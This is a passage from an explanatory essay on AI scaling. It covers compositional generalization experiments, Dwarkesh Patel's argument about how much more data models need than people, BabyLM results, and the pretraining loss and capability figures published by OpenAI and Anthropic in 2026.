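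For example, if one object has 1,000,000 training examples and the other has 100, the geometric mean is 10,000. A developer could raise it tenfold by collecting 9,900 more pictures of the rare object or 99 million more of the common one. Balancing the data should therefore improve accuracy on new combinations as well as on rare concepts.

These results are encouraging, but the test is lenient. In the main results, a model succeeds if the right picture is among its first ten choices. It could often do this by checking for each object separately, without distinguishing a dog chasing a man from a man chasing a dog. Wiedemer and colleagues warn that their predictions may not extend to scenes where several objects each have their own attributes. In examples with three or more objects, some pairs may also have appeared together in training. The lenient scoring could help explain why Qu and Xie,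 by contrast, found that CLIP does worse on pairs that rarely occur together.

### A million pairs from two thousand parts

A model that can combine what it knows needs far less data. With 1,000 objects and 1,000 attributes, there are a million possible pairs. A model that memorised pairs would need examples of all of them, but a model that learns the parts separately has only 2,000 things to learn. Adding 1,000 possible settings raises the number of combinations to a billion, but the number of parts to only 3,000.

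One way for a network to do this is to represent each picture as a sum, with one list of numbers for the object and another for the attribute. It can then work out a missing pair by arithmetic:

blue square = blue circle − red circle + red square.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proves that a network with such representations can learn to recognise every pair after seeing each object with two attributes and each attribute with two objects. The proof also assumes that the lists of numbers for different parts are sufficiently independent. In the example with 1,000 objects and 1,000 attributes, 2,000 of the million possible pairs would be enough, or 0.2%.

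The model still needs enough training examples of each of the 2,000 parts, and many of the parts will be rare in the data. Learning the parts separately keeps the data requirement from multiplying with every new feature, but the log-linear trend still applies to the parts.

A network also has to learn to represent pictures as sums. Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch on simple pictures that varied in two labelled features, such as colour and shape, and withheld some pairs of feature values for testing. In one experiment, each feature had three values, and the training pictures paired each value with two of the other feature's three values. The network was nearly perfect on those pairs, but its accuracy at naming a handwritten digit was about 78% lower when the digit appeared in a colour it had not been paired with in training.

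In another experiment, Uselis and colleagues gave the network four times as many pictures of the same pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This is not very surprising, because each value was paired with only one other value. If every square in the training data is red and every circle is blue, then however many pictures the network gets, it can't tell whether the label "red" refers to the colour or the shape until it sees a blue square or a red circle.

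The network did much better when it was trained on a wider range of pairs. With less than 10% of the possible pairs in training, it was no better than chance on the others. With 25% to 75%, its accuracy on unseen pairs was between 60% and 80%. Training had to cover more than 75% of the pairs before its accuracy exceeded 90% on most of the datasets and its internal representations were close to sums.

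The proof therefore gives a much more optimistic figure than the experiment. A network that had to see 75% of the million pairs would need 750,000, which is not much better than memorising them all. But Uselis and colleagues used features with far fewer than 1,000 values, and a network may need a smaller share of the pairs when there are more pairs.

### When more combinations help

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) gives evidence that the share does fall. The researchers built artificial tasks from a set of modules, each a grid of numbers. For each task, they added several grids together to make a small network, and the model being trained had to reproduce that network's outputs. The number of possible tasks grows roughly as *M*^*K*, where *M* is the number of modules and *K* is the number combined in each task. The researchers trained ordinary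 networks on some tasks and tested them on the rest.

As the number of possible tasks increased, the number that a network needed to see grew more slowly. Larger networks also did better on new tasks when they had enough training tasks, even though they had more capacity to memorise those they had seen. In one set of experiments, where each task combined up to three of 16 modules, the networks' outputs on new tasks accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct answers. This held whether the researchers described the task in words, in a scrambled code or through examples.

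Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate all of these tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to *M*, but they did not prove that ordinary training will find this solution.

The results depend on the training tasks. These have to include every module and connect the modules, so that no group of them appears only with its own members. The networks did noticeably worse when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common. Wiedemer and colleagues found the same bottleneck in CLIP. The paper's first title, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, was more sweeping and fits these conditions less well than the later one.

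Redhardt and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion than Uselis and colleagues, but the two groups studied different kinds of additional data. Uselis and colleagues found little benefit from more pictures of the same pairs, while Redhardt and colleagues found a large benefit from more combinations. A developer who collects more of the web gets some of both. New combinations may come slowly, because most adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, even when both words are common.

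A different design might reduce the number of examples needed. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that a single network tends to need more examples as a task's inputs vary in more ways. A network built from separate modules can sometimes need only a constant number, if its modules match the structure of the task. Redhardt and colleagues show that a network can learn to combine parts without such a design. But they agree that the type of network affects how much data it needs. In their experiments, transformers, the type used in most chatbots, did better than simpler networks.

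### From small networks to frontier models

Researchers use small models for these experiments because they need to control the training data. If a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a drawing or a combination is new to its model. Researchers who train their own models can show that one change in the data caused a change in accuracy, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did by removing renditions. They can also show that something is possible. Redhardt and colleagues trained networks that are a counterexample to the claim that ordinary neural networks can never learn to combine familiar parts in new ways.

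Small models are a poor guide to how well frontier models handle unfamiliar styles and combinations. A network that fails after seeing a handful of colours and shapes may do better with billions of varied pictures. Success on artificial tasks does not show that web data contain the right combinations, and Redhardt and colleagues call it an open question which real-world data would contain them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result on renditions to hold for larger datasets, since the gap stayed the same over a 14-fold range of dataset sizes. But Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion pairs, more than 1,700 times as many as in the largest of those datasets. None of these experiments includes the models released in 2026, and recognising a sketch is very different from solving a new problem in mathematics.

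Uselis and colleagues also looked for sums in the representations of larger models that others had already trained, including CLIP and DINOv2, an image network trained without captions. They used only two pairs for each value, as in their proof. On every dataset, the best model identified at least one of the two features in unseen pairs with more than 90% accuracy. CLIP was better at colours and DINOv2 at shapes, but neither achieved the perfect scores that exact sums would give. Pretraining had apparently taught these models part of the structure they need.

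Redhardt and colleagues tested four image generators, three of them versions of Stable Diffusion. They asked for unusual scenes, such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt, and had another model judge whether the pictures were right. They also tested whether a linear formula could recover the requested parts from the generator's internal numbers. Across 27 types of prompt, the formula worked better on the types that the generators drew more successfully, which accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success. This may be because some prompts are harder in every respect, but the small networks showed the same pattern. Earlier studies cited by Redhardt and colleagues found that image generators do worse as a prompt combines more concepts.

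## Comparing models with human learners

Children learn to talk, and to recognise a drawing of a dog, from far less data than any of these models use. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote an essay about this difference, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He doubts that developers have made models much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks AI has improved mainly because they have broadened and improved the training data.

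### Counting words and miles

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that makes 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which could be from 50,000 to more than a million times as many. His summary, "close to a million fold", is near the top of that range. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post that takes the opposite side, lists published figures for open models, from 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These are 74,000 to 200,000 times the human total.

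His second comparison is with a teenager, who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel thinks that even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world, this is at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. According to the LessWrong post, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised system. At 30 miles an hour, driving Waymo's total would take about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, and Tesla's about 3,600 times. Tesla's total is therefore within Patel's range, but Waymo's is within it only if we include the billions of miles it simulates.

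People can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, yet robots trained on them still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. This may be his cleanest comparison, because the person and the AI control the same machine, so the difference can't be due to the hardware.

### A network of unlimited size

Models may need more data than people because they are smaller than the brain, since larger models need less data. The network that steers a Tesla has to fit into 16 GB of memory, which leaves room for at most about 32 billion parameters. Patel puts frontier language models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, while the brain has 100 trillion or more synapses. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, which is very uncertain, developers might match human data efficiency by making networks 20 or 100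 times larger.

Patel replies that even an infinitely large network would need only about ten times less data to reach the same loss. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure follows from the Chinchilla formula, in which the reducible loss is *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b* for *N* parameters and *D* tokens.

1. A developer who divides a fixed compute budget optimally ends up with *a* × *A*/*N*^*a* = *b* × *B*/*D*^*b*. Otherwise, moving some compute from parameters to data, or back, would lower the loss.
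2. The size term is therefore *b*/*a* times the data term. With *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, this is 0.82, so the reducible loss is 1.82 × *B*/*D*^*b*.
3. With unlimited parameters, the size term disappears. The network can then reach the same loss with a smaller dataset *D*′, for which *B*/*D*′^*b* = 1.82 × *B*/*D*^*b*.
4. The saving is *D*/*D*′ = 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

The budget cancels out, so the saving is the same for small and large models. With the exponents from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, both 0.353, it is a factor of about 7. *Scaling hypothesis 2*, a LessWrong discussion of whether people just have more parameters, also puts the saving at about one order of magnitude, compared with a gap of three to six. The saving is larger if the original network was too small for its data, as it may be when a developer wants a model that is cheap to run. For a network a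 tenth of the optimal size, the saving is a factor of about 40, which still leaves most of the gap.

This holds only if the formula, which was fitted to networks with at most 16 billion parameters, also applies to an infinitely large one. The formula also assumes a fixed training recipe. Kim and colleagues estimate that a better recipe could reduce the data needed by a further factor of about five, although part of that reduction also comes from larger networks.

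A more basic problem is that people don't fit on the curve. As *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes, by 2022 language models were already better than people at predicting the next token. A person who has encountered 200 million words never reaches a frontier model's loss, but has learned other things instead. The calculation is good evidence that enlarging today's networks won't make them as sample-efficient as people, but it only compares models with other models.

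### Evolution, the senses and breadth

The comparison may be unfair if evolution has already done the brain's pretraining, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and he gives the genome's size as 3 GB. The correct figure is even smaller, about 750 MB, because each of the roughly 3 billion base pairs needs only two bits, not a byte, to distinguish the four bases. He thinks that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, but that the brain still has to do the equivalent of training its parameters within a lifetime.

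Good settings and goals could still greatly reduce the amount of data a model needs. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, estimates that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of decisions optimised by evolution, probably far more than the design of a language model. Curiosity may be one of them. Agent57, a program with a built-in reward for novelty, beat the standard human benchmark on every game in a set of 57 Atari video games, including some where rewards are so rare that many earlier programs had failed.

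Adults also learn quickly because of what they already know. The LessWrong post describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple platform game. Players normally finished in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when the researchers disguised the objects so that players could not tell a ladder from a monster. A fairer test therefore compares an educated adult with a pretrained model on learning something new.

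Patel thinks models do worse in that comparison too. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but developers hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write example answers and marking schemes. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times.

But a model can also learn from its prompt. Frontier models often pick up a new notation from one example, and can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. *35 Thoughts* asks whether such examples teach the model anything or only help it recall what it learned in training, and cites models' trouble with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. That evidence has weakened as scores have risen. The two sides are partly describing different processes, since models adapt quickly to material in the prompt but need many more examples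 to store a lasting skill in their parameters.

Another objection is that a word count leaves out nearly everything a child sees, hears and touches. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12. By this measure, a 12-year-old has received 15 times as much data as a model trained on forty trillion tokens of text, which contain about 1.6 × 10^14 bits. Patel instead counts sensory input in tokens, and estimates only tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood.

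Blind people are the usual counterexample. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who commented on the post, thinks vision makes up more than 99% of sensory data, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except where sight is directly relevant. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also finds the argument from raw bandwidth unconvincing. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no count, and a child in a signing family may see plenty of language. These cases show that bits are a poor measure of what a child learns from, but word counts aren't a good measure either, because a blind child still learns from touch, movement and other people's reactions.

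Models also learn a far wider range of things than any person, including dozens of languages and the details of law, medicine and programming. In the long-tail model with *s* = 0.4, a learner with 100,000 times as much data masters about 3,700 times as many items. If frontier models know thousands of times as much as an adult, breadth could account for much of the gap in word counts. Nobody has measured whether they do, and breadth would not explain why developers need so many examples for each additional skill.

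### Models with a child's share of data

Researchers can remove the difference in breadth by giving a model only as much data as a child gets. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) used a contrastive method like CLIP's to train a network on video from one child's head-mounted camera, paired with transcripts of the speech around the child. The network did not learn to hold a conversation, but it did learn to match many everyday words with the things they name, so a fairly general method can learn some first words from part of one child's experience.

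BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, tests more aspects of language. Participants train models on at most 100 million words, which the organisers regard as comparable to the amount a human learns from, or on at most 10 million (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). They may train on the same text about ten times.

Language models trained on 100 million words can learn grammar well. The BLiMP test checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair that differs in a small detail. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these models did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. They scored lower than both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. They also did much worse than children on the conversational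 conventions that let a listener work out what a speaker means.

The models did not reliably learn to pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mechanism needed for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A model therefore seems to need much more text than a child ever hears before it can learn quickly from a prompt, which weakens the best reply to Patel's point about learning new skills.

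Models trained on 10 million words learn still less. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading entries on the public leaderboard of 8 September 2026. The entries scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. They scored 36% to 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 37.5%, and 17% to 29% on questions about where an object is after someone has moved it. But at Patel's rate, a child encounters 10 million words in less than a year, and a one-year-old would not do well on these tests either.

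Adding images to the training data has not helped so far. No BabyLM entry trained on both images and text has beaten the organisers' baselines, though the image data they supplied may have limited the entries' performance. These results don't support the idea that models need so much text because they can't see.

Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first competition that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-scale dataset, but not yet in the way a person plausibly would. Some later successes depend indirectly on much larger datasets. The model described in *Qwenfant* (2026) scored 11 points above the baseline and led the multilingual track when submitted, but its developers had used a large language model to summarise and translate the training text.

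### When low efficiency matters

Human brains reach general ability with far less language than current models use, so better learning methods must be possible. Some already exist for narrow tasks. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns to predict how a video game will respond and uses those predictions to plan, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. But on Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such methods mostly save data by using more computation on each example.

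*AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, draws the stronger conclusion that AGI is probably not close, partly because language models don't learn the way a general intelligence would. This follows if "general intelligence" includes the ability to learn from little data. But if AGI means matching people at most kinds of intellectual work, a system could qualify even if it needed enormous amounts of data to learn each kind.

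Patel himself explains why the expense may not matter. Nobody would train a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Developers can afford to train a model that way because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. If a skill costs $1 billion to train and people use it 10 billion times, training adds ten cents to the cost of each use. The LessWrong post argues similarly that models could stay 100 times less data-efficient than people and still automate jobs rapidly.

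Collecting examples of a problem in advance saves no effort if the problem comes up only once. Patel expects laboratories to do well at the common tasks of analysts and accountants, because they can collect examples of those tasks in advance. Other jobs present problems every day that are far from anything in the training data, and he counts software engineering among them. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. How well this protects human workers depends on how often their problems are new and whether a model can solve a new problem using the information in its prompt.

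According to Patel, the laboratories plan to handle such jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. BabyLM offers a small example of an automated system working on sample efficiency. Yang and colleagues describe the leading entry, for which their automated research system, Qiushi Engine, developed the training method and ran the experiments. The entry scored 42.25 overall, against 41.80 for the best entry from another team.

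## Pretraining loss at the frontier laboratories

The companies that train the largest models usually treat their pretraining figures as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes, so for a long time outsiders could only guess whether the loss of these models was still falling. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, replied with Anthropic's on 4 December. They were debating whether laboratories should use loss to set a safety limit on development, but the figures also bear on the forum's third step, from slow improvement to diminishing returns in general capability.

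### OpenAI's series

Pachocki reports log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training.

The last column of the table converts each loss *L* into a typical probability for the correct next token, e^−*L*.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
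| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.90 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Pachocki's text gives the values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the others appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. Microsoft's figure comes from a statement by Mustafa Suleyman, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in his newsletter, thezvi. Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test set and uses the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so its figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Suleyman puts MAI-2 Base in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

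Pachocki associates these seemingly small differences in loss with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning steps. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and that model began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses.

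Mowshowitz accepts this account of events but doubts that it shows lower loss caused the progress in mathematics. Loss and most other obstacles to solving mathematical problems decrease over time, so lower loss would correlate with better results even if it had contributed little.

### Three flat years and a steep fall

The loss of OpenAI's base models, apart from GPT-4.5, hardly changed from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, then dropped quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

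During the flat years, many people concluded that more pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Press reports from late 2024 described disappointing gains from larger models, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm them. According to Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pretraining about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, which it then "quietly retired".

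GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the models before it. But it compared poorly with o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier and had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. On an index of general capability that Anthropic uses, GPT-4o scores 127, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o1 scores 142.5. The larger pretraining run produced a better base model, but OpenAI had already gained more by training a weaker base model to reason.

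OpenAI then concentrated on reasoning. By outside estimates, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it came out six months later. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests that they share a base model, and every new product built on an old base adds another point at the same loss. Much of the flat stretch therefore shows that OpenAI was not scaling up pretraining, and is weak evidence about what would have happened if it had.

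Pachocki attributes the drop in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread, gives a similar explanation in more detail. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, and five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. That was long enough for OpenAI to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and use its unused compute.

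gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. If it is right, part of the steep fall is a backlog clearing, and the pace since February may not last.

The size of the acceleration also depends on how we count GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing similar losses for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, so part of the steep decline only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached in early 2025. If we count only the models that set a new record, the loss fell by 0.034 in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.115 in the 21 months from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The annual rate of decline therefore rose roughly fourfold, from about 0.02 to about 0.07.

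### Anthropic's curve

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As 机器之心 reports, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then stayed the same for the next two versions of Sonnet. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, reached 0.237. Three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 have losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

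机器之心 describes this curve as much steeper in 2026. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the November model. But the chart plots the November model before its release and the earlier models at their release dates, often months after Anthropic had finished training them. Among released models alone, the loss has fallen by only 0.02 to 0.03 a year since April, a range that reflects conflicting reports of whether Fable 5.2 dates from September or November. The loss did fall faster across the three unreleased models, by 0.013 in three months, but three points are weak evidence of a trend.

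Anthropic's losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean its models predict text better. The two companies use different test data, and the choice of unit can also make a large difference. Suleyman suggests that laboratories report bits per byte, which does not depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / (number of bytes × ln 2).

If a token of code averaged four bytes, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 per token would be about 0.27 bits per byte, close to the range of Anthropic's figures. Percentage changes are easier to compare than raw values because any constant factor between the units cancels out.

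### Loss and general capability

To compare loss with ability, Kaplan uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. In its basic form, the index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness α. It chooses the values that best fit the known results, with an expected score of

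1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model therefore gets a high *C* by doing well on difficult benchmarks, and two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the ECI with better estimates of uncertainty. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 180 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 90.

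Anthropic calls its internal version AECI. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configuration available to the public, so comparisons within one company are more reliable than comparisons between the two. The figures in the table come from 机器之心. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports the same values for most of the older models, with some rounding.

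| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
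| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Models can become more capable without a fall in pretraining loss. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rises by 22 points while the loss barely changes. Across the three Sonnet models, the score rises by 10.5 points with no change in loss. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and so is not reflected in the loss. Pachocki agrees that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

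Better pretraining also seems to raise the scores. GPT-4.5 beats GPT-4o by 10 points, and OpenAI trained neither to reason at length. Among the Claude models of 2026, those with lower losses mostly score higher, although the August model scores 3.6 points lower than Fable 5.2 at nearly the same loss. Newer models have usually had better post-training as well, so it is hard to tell how much of this pattern comes from pretraining.

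Pretraining loss and ECI scores also began improving faster at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began growing roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when its pretraining loss was flat. According to 机器之心's account of the METR analysis, the steep fall in loss since early 2026 has not brought a comparable acceleration in ECI. Nobody can therefore convert a given fall in loss into a fixed number of capability points, which the forum's third step would require.

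### How much of the fall might be an artifact

Ord, who argued that scaling curves are bad news, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, thinks this is unlikely but possible. Several features of the data make it worth checking.

One is the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed from cl100k, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k with GPT-4o. Its chart may not correct for the change. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more of the text and is harder to predict, so GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would equal about 0.86 per old token. GPT-4o might then have improved on GPT-4 more than the flat stretch between them suggests. But the switch came in 2024, so it can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

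OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over *n* independent tokens has a standard error of 1.5/√*n*, which would reach 0.05 only if the set had about 900 tokens or fewer. Tokens in the same file are not independent, so the same precision requires more tokens than this formula suggests, but chance is still unlikely to explain a fall of 0.14. Differences between models are also less noisy than individual scores, because every model is tested on the same code.

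The kind of text in the test is a more serious concern, because a developer could lower the loss by training on more code, or on code that resembles OpenAI's, without improving the model as much on anything else. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their training data make their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general capabilities. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that may bring future gains. A change in that share during 2026 could bend the curve for code much more than the curve for ordinary prose.

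OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Anthropic's loss, measured on different test data, fell by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Fable 5.2 in the autumn of 2026. The overall improvement is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of OpenAI's test set. The sharp bend in OpenAI's curve has less support, since Anthropic's curve bends much less.

### Progress per year and progress per unit of compute

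Both companies plot loss against time, whereas the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 relate loss to compute, data and model size. The forum's claim is about what developers get for additional inputs, which these plots do not show. The steep fall would be compatible with severely diminishing returns if OpenAI had increased its training compute a hundredfold in 2026, but it would have come entirely from better methods and data if compute had stayed constant. Raschka would still like to see the plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

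Even with compute figures, we would need to know the irreducible loss. Pachocki writes that OpenAI does not know its value for this code. He expects visible progress to slow as models approach it, while smaller improvements in loss represent larger gains in intelligence. The table shows how much the extra compute needed to reduce the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 depends on the irreducible loss. It uses the Chinchilla curve, in which the reducible loss is proportional to *C*^−0.154.

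| Assumed floor | Reducible loss removed | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 35% | 17 times |
| 0.7 | 70% | about 2,500 times |

The exponent comes from models trained on web text in 2022, so these are illustrations rather than estimates. But they show that the same two measurements could represent a modest improvement or a very large one.

GPT-4.5 is the closest available data point on compute, but estimating the floor from it gives a figure that is too high. On the Chinchilla curve, ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.034 below GPT-4's. If that was 30% of GPT-4's reducible loss, that loss was only 0.11 and the floor was about 0.80. An observer in 2025 could have concluded that pretraining was nearly finished. OpenAI's models have since gone well below 0.80, so some part of the calculation must have been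 wrong. GPT-4.5 may have used its compute inefficiently, the exponent may be smaller for code, or the change of tokenizer may have hidden part of the improvement.

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, who wrote the 2020 scaling paper with Kaplan and others, says people overestimate how much compute the company's models take. He says most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. By the figures Ord uses, that is about five times the compute of GPT-4 and half that of GPT-4.5. Fable 5 outscores GPT-4.5 by 33 points on AECI, so if it is one of the models that used less than 10^26 FLOP, it did so with less training compute.

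Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which he thinks has contributed more to recent gains in capability than compute has. He thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. His explanation weakens the prediction that progress will stop when training runs can no longer grow, but it also makes Anthropic's record poor evidence that larger runs alone would have been enough. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model either and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Since both statements give only an upper limit, we can't calculate how much compute grew between 3.7 Sonnet and its successors.

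The figure of 10^26 FLOP also covers only one training run, and it is unclear whether it includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A method that reduces the compute needed for the final run may have taken thousands of trial runs to find. And if a laboratory uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's total excludes the compute used to train the large model.

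## Reasoning training and results on new problems

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning made OpenAI's o1 far more capable than GPT-4o at the same pretraining loss. Neither method needs more web data, but their returns may still diminish. They may also help models reason beyond their training data, because trial and error can find solutions that nobody has written down.

### Learning from attempts

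Reinforcement learning suits tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass certain tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) use a typical procedure in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

1. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, each consisting of written reasoning and a final answer.
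2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
4. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

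Reasoning training doesn't require people to write out solutions, and it can use the same problems many times. Khatri and colleagues increased the training compute by repeatedly training a model on the same collection of about 52,000 mathematics problems. The model kept improving on 1,000 held-out problems from the same source.

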